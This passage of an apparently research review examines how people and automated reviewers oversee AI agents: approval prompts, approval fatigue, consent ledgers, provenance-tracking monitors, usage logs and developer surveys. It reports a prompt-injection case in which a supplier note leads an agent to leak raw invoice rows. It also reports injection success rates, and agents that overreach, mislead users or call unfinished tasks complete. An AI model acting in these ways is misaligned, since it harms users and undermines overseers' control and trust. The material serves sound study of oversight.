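The study doesn't show whether the faster work was also good. Long and colleagues confirmed that each completed task matched a real change in the code, but they neither required people to review the code nor measured how many errors people caught. Some comments suggest a drawback. One developer became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect an agent's work closely. Two others said that switching between agents by hand had forced them to remember what each one was doing, and the dashboard removed that reminder.

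So ParallelPilot let people oversee more agents at once, but it didn't necessarily improve the quality of their checks. It also wouldn't flag an agent that keeps working after an error, such as the research agent with the old price list.

### Checks that exposed errors

The silent defects provide the best evidence on which checks are useful. When people tested a risk specific to the task, they fixed the defect in 26 of 40 cases. In the other 31 cases, where most people reran an example, asked the agent in general terms to check its own code or relied on the required tests, they fixed two. Better programmers probably write better tests and are also better at repairs, so the tests don't explain the whole difference. But a task-specific test can expose a defect, as in the billing example, where the refund test has a known right answer and the defective code gives a different one.

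The right test depends on how the error arose. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 44 runs in which the team's own verification had failed. The error began with a wrong decision in 16 runs, an invented fact in another 16, a garbled handover between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a faulty brief in two. Finding an invented fact requires checking the source, while finding a faulty brief requires comparing it with what the user originally asked. In the supplier job, the manager could test the coder's formula with an order whose cost she already knows, but the formula would pass and the old price would remain.

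Stating agents' assumptions helps people check choices that no test can mark as wrong. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agents assumed that the family lived outside Washington, whose residents paid a different price at the aquarium. Only two of the 12 participants noticed. A line reading "assumes you are not a Washington resident" would have shown everyone the assumption. People in the later studies praised lists of assumptions, and two used one to find an error.

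People still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers when using the interface that included the lists. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the lists by hand, and lists generated by software might leave out the assumption that matters. It seems reasonable that two participants were suspicious of very short lists.

A summary of evidence is more useful if the person can act on it. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. If the agent searched for apartments in the wrong city, the person can correct the city and see the new results. In a study with 14 people, the tool reduced the time and effort they spent on tasks they completed correctly. It found 86% of the pages people needed for verification, but it can only show pages the agent visited. If the researcher agent opened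 an old price list and never opened the current one, the tool could highlight the relevant line in the old list for the manager, but she would have to think of looking for the current one.

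## Experiments on whether people refuse dangerous actions

Dangerous requests are rare, and an approval prompt may not show what makes them dangerous. Prompts can therefore be hard to answer well, even though each one concerns only one action and looks easier to check than a finished report. Every experiment in this section used a single agent, real or simulated, so none tests how people respond to requests from a team of agents.

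### One dangerous command per session

The largest experiment is the one Anthropic cited when it made auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code. The 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study, worked in an environment built for the test, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm because only the text had changed.

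The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
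| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than auto mode stopped alone. For that gain, people would have had to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second opinion would have helped most. If their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. The commands that auto mode allowed probably looked harmless to people too.

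The setting may have made the testers less careful than developers are with their own work. It's hard to judge whether a deletion matters in unfamiliar code, and someone may reasonably assume a test environment contains nothing worth protecting. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care, and these commands were meant to be clearly dangerous. It's also unclear how experienced the testers were, since Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text of its announcement and "paid developers" in a chart.

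More importantly, Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in this study. The earlier figure of 0.4% for auto mode comes from an older version run on different material, and there is no figure for the testers.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since the same announcement promotes auto mode as a way to let agents work longer without interruption. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resembled the ones auto mode was built to block. A favourable choice of commands seems unlikely to explain all of a 75-point gap, but it could explain some of it. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression". The later study doesn't contradict this, because it measured what a large group of testers did, not what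 a careful reviewer can do.

### Refusals late in a session

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session and about 5% of those they saw after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same throughout. The testers' decline is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue so far, and it supports Turan's assumption that a reviewer's catch rate falls as the number of reviews grows.

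The experiment doesn't show the exact shape of the decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, they would account for part of the drop. Still, the late refusal rate of 5% is very low. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts in ordinary use, so late in a session the testers may have treated a dangerous command much like any other.

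Reviews of agents' code on GitHub show a similar pattern over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by agents, 11,429 reviews in total. Their approval rate was 30.1% in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth of the reviews, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient overall.

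These records can't distinguish fatigue from justified trust, because nobody measured whether the agents' code improved. Better code would need fewer comments and deserve more approvals. The median wait for a reviewer's response also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time the code spent in a queue. Changes in quality don't affect the tester study, because a dangerous command is no safer after 50 prompts than after five.

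### A permitted action that completes a forbidden job

Even an attentive person can approve a dangerous action if the approval prompt leaves out what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the external auditor. Text injected through a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. Sending the file is forbidden only because of the raw rows the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

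Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the proposed action to earlier events. A local violation is visible in the action itself. The third recipient in the supplier job is a local violation because the manager allowed only two. If the mail sender instead wrote to the right two colleagues but attached a confidential contract named "comparison", the violation would be cumulative, and a prompt showing the recipients would not reveal it.

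The experiment tested four ways to present such requests on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per interface. Each person did two practice trials and then decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total. The requests came from fixed scenarios about email, shared documents and purchasing, some with up to 12 earlier steps.

| Interface | What the person sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
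|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | Also the details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | Also the user's original restriction and all earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

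The consent ledger follows four design principles. The first is to restate the user's intent, so the screen quotes "summary totals only" word for word to save the person from having to remember it. The second is to tie the approval to the exact action. The screen shows the tool, file and recipient as recorded by separate software, and if any of them changes after the review, the software checks the action again. Otherwise someone could approve one file and the agent could send another. The agent's own description would be a poor basis for approval, since in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was misleading them.

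The third principle is to combine the action and its history in one statement of the consequence. In the invoice example, the statement is that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. This isn't labeled a violation, so the person still has to compare it with the restriction. The fourth principle is to keep every claim checkable by linking the statement to the recorded events behind it and noting any missing evidence.

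Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points from the conventional prompt to the log, and by another 8.3 points from the log to the ledger. People answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly with the conventional prompt, 77% with the log and 82% with the ledger.

Only the last step, from log to ledger, tests whether better organisation helps, because both contain the same facts. Its effect is also the least certain. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. Each person judged six unsafe requests, so two unusually careless people in the log group could have produced most of the difference. After adjusting for differences between people and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a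 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

If the true rates are 32.5% and 24.2%, researchers would need about 450 unsafe requests per interface for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every decision were independent. That is nearly four times as many as in this study. The total fall from 55.0% to 24.2% is much less likely to be due to chance.

The drop in approval of legitimate requests matters more when dangerous requests are rarer than in the study, where half were unsafe. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous, people with the conventional prompt would stop 2.3 dangerous actions on average and refuse 83 good ones. With the ledger, they would stop 3.8 and refuse 141, and reviewing would take more than nine hours instead of four and a half. These figures would hold only if people stayed as alert as they were in the study even though only one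 request in 200 was dangerous. An interface this demanding makes sense for a small number of consequential actions, such as sending files outside the company, but not for every command.

The ledger also gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and a diagram of the chain might work better. Such chains would probably be common in a team, where data can also pass through several agents.

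### What the monitor can decide without a person

In the user study, every statement on the ledger's screen was correct. In real use, a monitor would have to work out the consequence. It records each tool call and keeps track of which files came from which. If an agent writes a file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to z_k, the monitor assigns it all of their ancestors:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

L is the set of sources a file may contain. The symbol ⊇ means that the new file's set includes every source in the other files' sets, even if the agent copied only part of those files. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the file's ancestry with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when its record is incomplete, so that missing evidence doesn't count as evidence of safety.

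Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 violating actions and 120 harmless ones. It flagged 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and answered "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on the harmless actions and answered "unknown" for two. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. The number of cumulative violations it caught fell to 48 without the record of where files came from, and to 16 without any memory of earlier steps. A person looking at a single prompt is in much the same position as the monitor without memory.

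They then let the monitor block actions directly, including those it rated "unknown". One agent, running on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, carried out an unsafe action in 52 of 120 runs with malicious content (43.3%) when the software approved everything, and in 6 of 120 (5.0%) when the monitor could block. For a second agent, running on Qwen3-8B, the number of unsafe runs fell from 58 to 7. With blocking, each agent completed four fewer of 120 harmless jobs. The baseline was automatic approval, so the test doesn't show how much the monitor would add to a careful person's review.

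The good results also depend on complete records. When part of the record was missing, the monitor caught only 64% of cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" cut the share of harmless jobs completed to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the "unknown" cases to a person with an explanation of what is missing. That seems a better use of the person's attention than asking them about everything, if they can find the missing facts.

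In a team, the conservative rule for tracking files could lead the monitor to treat nearly all of the work as confidential. Suppose the orchestrator in the supplier job reads a confidential contract and then tells the researcher to start with supplier A. Under the rule, that instruction and everything the researcher wrote afterwards would count as derived from the contract. Tracking which facts a message contains would avoid this, but an error in the tracking could then let confidential data through.

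Tests of auto mode under attack also did not include people. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks. The reviewer made a larger difference in OpenAI's Codex, where 19.03% of attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when it had full access and 5.83% succeeded when the reviewer was on.

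### When a reviewer passes the decision back

An automated reviewer can block a suspicious action or ask a person about it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, shows how much that choice can matter. In her experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 11 actions that its tasks required and seven that overreached, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages without being asked.

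One group approved or refused every action. They refused 60% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the necessary actions. For a second group, a model first decided which actions could run and which needed a person's approval. It sent ten actions for approval, including all seven cases of overreach, but people approved those seven 46% of the time.

The second group also got only 10 prompts, compared with 18 for the first, and most were for overreach, but they refused slightly less of it. Fewer, riskier requests didn't make people more careful here, although the short session left little time for fatigue to build up. The prompts described each action neutrally and gave no reason for asking. Explaining the risk the model had identified might have worked better.

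A third group of 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant requested approval. They then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action (interval 8 to 32), but its members felt no less in control.

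Yan can't explain why the people who wrote rules approved so much. They were prompted only about actions they had chosen to be asked about, so the 67% leaves out the strictest people, who answered "never". But the group as a whole still blocked less. People may also feel that the system is already protecting them when they have just written its rules. In practice, only "never" is a firm limit.

An action can also overreach without being dangerous. In the group asked to approve each action individually, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many of them may have welcomed. Excluding that action raises the group's refusal rate from 60% to 68%.

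### Why refusal rates differ so much

In a browser game, players had to approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure, after a warning that some were threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs of the game and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats. Players missed a third of these overall, but only 12% of the obviously destructive ones. 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The evidence is informal, because anyone could play as often as they liked and nothing was at stake.

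| Experiment | Requests that people should have refused | Share of those refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's coding sessions | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.7% | 5.9% |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |
| Hossain and colleagues, consent ledger | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |

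Part of the gap between 13.6% and 75.8% comes from the ledger. A Claude Code prompt shows the command, so the fairest comparison is with Hossain and colleagues' second interface, which showed the exact action. People using it refused 56.7% of unsafe requests. Fatigue explains another part, since Hossain and colleagues' participants answered only 12 requests, but Anthropic's testers refused just 17% even early in a session. Difficulty can't explain the remaining gap either, because Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, while many of the violations in Hossain and colleagues' study were hidden in earlier steps.

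The most likely explanations are what people expected and what they were trying to do. Hossain and colleagues' participants had to approve or refuse requests, and on average half of those requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were trying to complete coding tasks, and nearly every prompt they saw was routine. No experiment has varied these two conditions separately, so their relative importance is unknown. Anthropic's set-up is closer to everyday use of a coding agent, while Hossain and colleagues' is closer to the work of a compliance officer who reviews a few selected requests.

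People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it affects trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners as well as students. One possible reason is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Another is that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, which can be sensible when most alarms would be false.

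Anthropic's missing false-refusal rate matters here too, because it would show whether its testers were worse at recognising danger or just more inclined to say yes. A standard measure of recognition is

d′ = z(dangerous requests refused) − z(harmless requests refused)

where z converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve. People with Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt had a d′ of about 1.26, and those with the ledger about 1.77, so the ledger group was better at telling the requests apart and not merely more cautious. If Anthropic's testers refused about 1% of harmless prompts, their d′ would be roughly the same as with the conventional prompt, and their low catch rate would come from a habit of approving. If they refused 5%, it would be only about 0.5, and they would have had real trouble recognising the dangerous command. The first problem calls for a change in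 what people expect, and the second for better information.

People can also avoid harm by becoming more cautious, without recognising what is wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did some web tasks alone and supervised recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a browser, on others. The websites contained manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. With the agent, people avoided 10 of the 16 designs more often than when they worked alone, two less often, and the other four every time in both conditions. Yet they reported noticing fewer manipulations with the agent, because they concentrated on its actions. Many simply stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping kept them safe in the experiment, but it would also block legitimate work, and it fails when a dangerous action looks normal.

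Adding known test cases might keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes. A T was present in 10% of trials. When the researchers added 50 extra trials that always contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Later experiments suggest that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common.

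A company could do something similar by occasionally replacing the text of an approval prompt with a dangerous request that can't run, as Anthropic did in its study. The company would also learn how often each reviewer catches these requests. However, finding a letter is much simpler than judging a command, and the benefit in Becker and colleagues' experiments was largest for targets that resembled the test cases. Practice prompts about deleted files might do little to help the manager notice an extra recipient on an email.

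## Usage records and surveys of people who supervise agents

Usage records show what people decide but rarely whether they were right, because in everyday use nobody marks dangerous requests in advance. Nearly all the published records come from coding agents, especially Claude Code, where the user deals with one main agent that can start subagents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the main agent used a subagent in 48% of its Claude Code sessions. Figures from these records therefore mix single agents with small teams, and no source reports the two separately.

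### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

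Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. But most turns may need no intervention, and the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, so the low interruption rate doesn't show whether experienced users supervise effectively.

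The switch to automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions, though it could explain some of it, because interrupting is then the only way to stop an action midway. To explain the whole rise, people would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in automatically approved sessions and only 1% in the rest, assuming both kinds of session have the same number of turns. A gap that wide seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of how closely people watch.

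The experienced users may also have differed from the others to begin with. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have already preferred automatic approval when they started. The records do show that experienced users review fewer actions in advance. But the study didn't measure how many errors they miss, so it's unclear whether they make up for this by watching more closely.

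In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, people had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. The common reasons listed do not include stopping a harmful action.

Claude assigned these reasons, and the researchers could not read the sessions because of privacy rules. Anthropic later let three outside research groups study its usage data in a similar way. It warns that conversations can end up in misleading categories if a question is poorly worded. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

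The February study also sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible. If software could reliably identify those calls, asking a person about each one would take little time.

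### Questions during the work and corrections afterwards

Anthropic found that Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary of the study by Cosmic, a software company, Claude Code asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) or to collect test results and other diagnostic information (21%), and less often to get approval for an action (11%).

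Baumann and colleagues found that agents asked far fewer questions. Their collection contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. The difference is partly because these sessions include tasks of every difficulty. They are also more recent and come from early adopters working on open-source code. Neither study checked whether the agent asked at the right moments.

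Most corrections come after the agent has finished a turn. The SWE-chat users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the work, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. A language model labelled the pushback, after the researchers had compared several models with human labels. The Decoder's point about the 90% of turns therefore understates how much people supervise, because it leaves out people who wait for the agent to finish and then ask for a fix. Waiting is fine for code that nobody has used yet, but it would be too late for the supplier email.

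Frequent pushback didn't make the code secure either. A user who tries out a program will notice a broken button much sooner than a security hole. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user finally saved to the project. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, but an automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents both contributed and 0.12 when people wrote everything. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the agent's larger share isn't necessarily the cause.

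Users also kept more of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code (65%) than in mixed sessions (56%). Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the code may have been better or that users may have checked it less closely.

### Prompts, plans and standing rules

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users were accepting 97% of approval prompts by August 2026, compared with the 93% it reported in March. They rejected 39% of plans, however. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people click through prompts by reflex but look more closely at plans.

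Another possible explanation is that a plan gives people more to object to. Suppose a user disagrees with 3% of individual decisions and rejects any plan that contains at least one of them. The user would then reject about 39% of plans with 16 independent decisions (1 − 0.97^16). The same level of attention could therefore produce both figures. The plan rejections still show that many users use plan review to change the agent's approach, which fits Anthropic's case for reviewing plans.

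Many actions never trigger a request for approval, because users have written standing rules that allow them. In June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had a rule that lets some kind of shell command run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% allowed every shell command, but another 43% had rules such as one allowing any Python program. Those rules are hardly narrower, since a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. If both percentages refer to all command-line users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, nearly all the people with a rule had effectively allowed everything.

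A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users of Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with protections switched off. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration with constant prompts, which also leads people to approve commands they don't understand. If they are right, adding more prompts could reduce the number of actions a person reviews.

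The standing rules make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret, because it covers only the requests that still reach a person. If the rules remove mostly routine requests, the rest should be riskier, and careful users would refuse a larger share of them. Instead, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3% between the two reports. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the agents also improved, the user base changed, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured either figure.

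### What a 97% approval rate can show

A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous, a reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30. A careful reviewer might refuse all five dangerous actions and another 25 because they would rather do the job differently. A careless reviewer with the same approval rate, who refused 30 at random, would have about a 14% chance of stopping at least one of the five.

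Automated reviewers don't get tired, and they approve about as much as people do. Trębacz and colleagues report a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%. But in a separate test, it refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent had gone too far.

Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer in Cursor, another programming agent, blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The three products send different kinds of action for review, so the small differences between their rates mean little.

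A refusal by one of these reviewers often doesn't reach the user. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals and asked the user about the other three, whereas in manual mode the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. Cursor's automated mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats.

The experiment with 1,053 testers, which used commands known to be dangerous, is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97%. A company could learn more from its own records if it kept the reasons for refusals or had a second person review a random sample of approved actions.

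### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the outcomes of manual approval and auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 was equivalent to deleting rows from a production database. Harm at or above that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had lower rates at every other severity level tested.

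The users chose which mode to work in. Anthropic didn't make auto mode generally available until 10 July, so people who used it in May and June, or their companies, had opted into a preview. These users may have been more experienced or had better-protected systems. The bias could also run the other way, since people might have chosen auto mode for long jobs with more chances to go wrong. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random, or at least match users by experience and task.

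Comparing only flagged sessions could also make one mode look safer when both cause the same amount of harm. Suppose people ran equally many sessions in each mode, and 63 in each caused serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Longer sessions could easily lead to extra flags because they contain more actions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged in each mode, so readers also can't calculate a margin of error.

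The grading may also favour auto mode. The grading model had to judge whether the user had asked for each action, and auto mode's misses usually came from misjudging consent. If the grading model tends to make the same mistakes, it would wrongly treat some harmful actions that auto mode allowed as ones the user had requested, and the 2.4% would be too low. People could test this by regrading a sample without knowing which mode each action came from.

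Manual approval in this comparison also doesn't mean that a person considered every action. Standing rules are so common that some of the harmful actions may never have caused a prompt. The comparison is therefore mainly relevant to choosing a default for ordinary users. Its result agrees with the tester experiment, so auto mode plausibly prevents some harm in practice, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

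### How developers describe their supervision

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how they supervise them. About half (105 of the 202 who answered) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore a poor predictor of how carefully someone answers approval prompts.

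The 61% figure may overstate the problem, because it includes anyone who often approved even one type of action without close review. For individual types, the share of all respondents who did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues point out that this can be reasonable for a familiar or low-risk action. It is harder to defend for reading passwords. Developers can also review an agent's code later, but a command can leak a file without changing the code. Only 20% of developers kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them.

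Developers who knew of problems with agents reported being less careful about approving their actions. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. The reasons aren't clear from the survey. People who pay attention to security may be more willing to admit to lapses, or they may rely on other protections.

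The developers intervened for much the same reasons as in Anthropic's records. The most common were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky command. But when asked where an agent should pause for them, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose unclear instructions. Developers apparently want a say in dangerous actions even though they mostly intervene over misunderstandings.

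How much freedom an agent gets depends more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in reported autonomy, while differences between activities such as planning and testing accounted for only 2%. The remaining 70% includes how each developer treats particular activities, along with measurement error. Developers who allowed more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they had no more safeguards than other developers. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams of developers agree on permissions. That seems sensible, since otherwise the same agent could need approval to change a database on one person's computer but not on a colleague's.

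Of the 203 developers, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The hardest were understanding code they hadn't written (59%), following changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Approval prompts added to the burden, but removing them would leave the most demanding work in place.

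Half the developers said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was slightly more common among those who found prompts and other interruptions demanding, or who struggled to monitor agents while doing something else. Agents' own reports were of limited help, since 41% of developers often saw an agent call a task finished when parts were missing or broken.

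Wu and colleagues also asked an open-ended question about what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy. They sorted 175 answers into four categories, and an answer could belong to more than one.

| What the agent should be | What developers asked for | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Correct work that fits the project, and agents that check it themselves | 66% |
| Observable | A clear account of what the agent does and why, and questions instead of guesses | 35% |
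| Bounded | Limits on access, approval points and protection for sensitive data | 34% |
| Reversible | Ways to undo changes or contain the damage | 19% |

59% of the answers asked for at least one of the last three. A more accurate agent would therefore not be enough for many developers, who also want to see, limit or undo what it does. These are stated preferences, though, and the habit of writing very broad permission rules suggests that people don't always use the limits they already have.

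The survey sample isn't representative. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and 64% of respondents lived in the United States. They discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast. The answers also depend on how accurately people remember and report their own behaviour, and developers may mean different things by "close review". The percentages are better treated as evidence that these habits are common among active users than as estimates for all developers.

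### What online communities mean by control

People who agree that humans should stay in control may want different things. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two Reddit communities that had just formed around new agent systems, OpenClaw and Moltbook. OpenClaw is software for running an agent on one's own computer, and Moltbook is a social network where agents post and vote while people mostly watch. The data covers 865 posts and 1,868 comments, nearly all from the eight days after both communities became active on 30 January.

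In the OpenClaw community, control mainly meant guardrails, such as rules on who may run what, spending limits and ways to reverse mistakes. In the Moltbook community, it was more about legitimacy. People discussed whether an agent's words were really its own, who was responsible for them and how much to trust them.

This contrast is more convincing than the percentages reported with it. Shi and DiFranzo used software to group words that tend to occur together into three topics, and one person then labelled each topic. By this count, "human control" made up 55% of OpenClaw threads and 20% of Moltbook threads. But none of the three topics has "control", "permission" or "approval" among its ten most typical words, which include general terms such as "agent", "use", "run" and "post", so a second person could reasonably have labelled the topics differently. The posts also cover only eight days,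 which is too short to show whether either community kept these concerns.

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that one kind of control won't serve both communities. A permission limit can stop an agent from running a harmful command, but readers would still need a label identifying the author to know who is responsible for what the agent posts. The manager in the supplier job would need both her limit on recipients and a label showing that a price came from a supplier's old web page rather than from the orchestrator, so she could better decide whether to believe it.

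## Cases where agents acted without approval or against it

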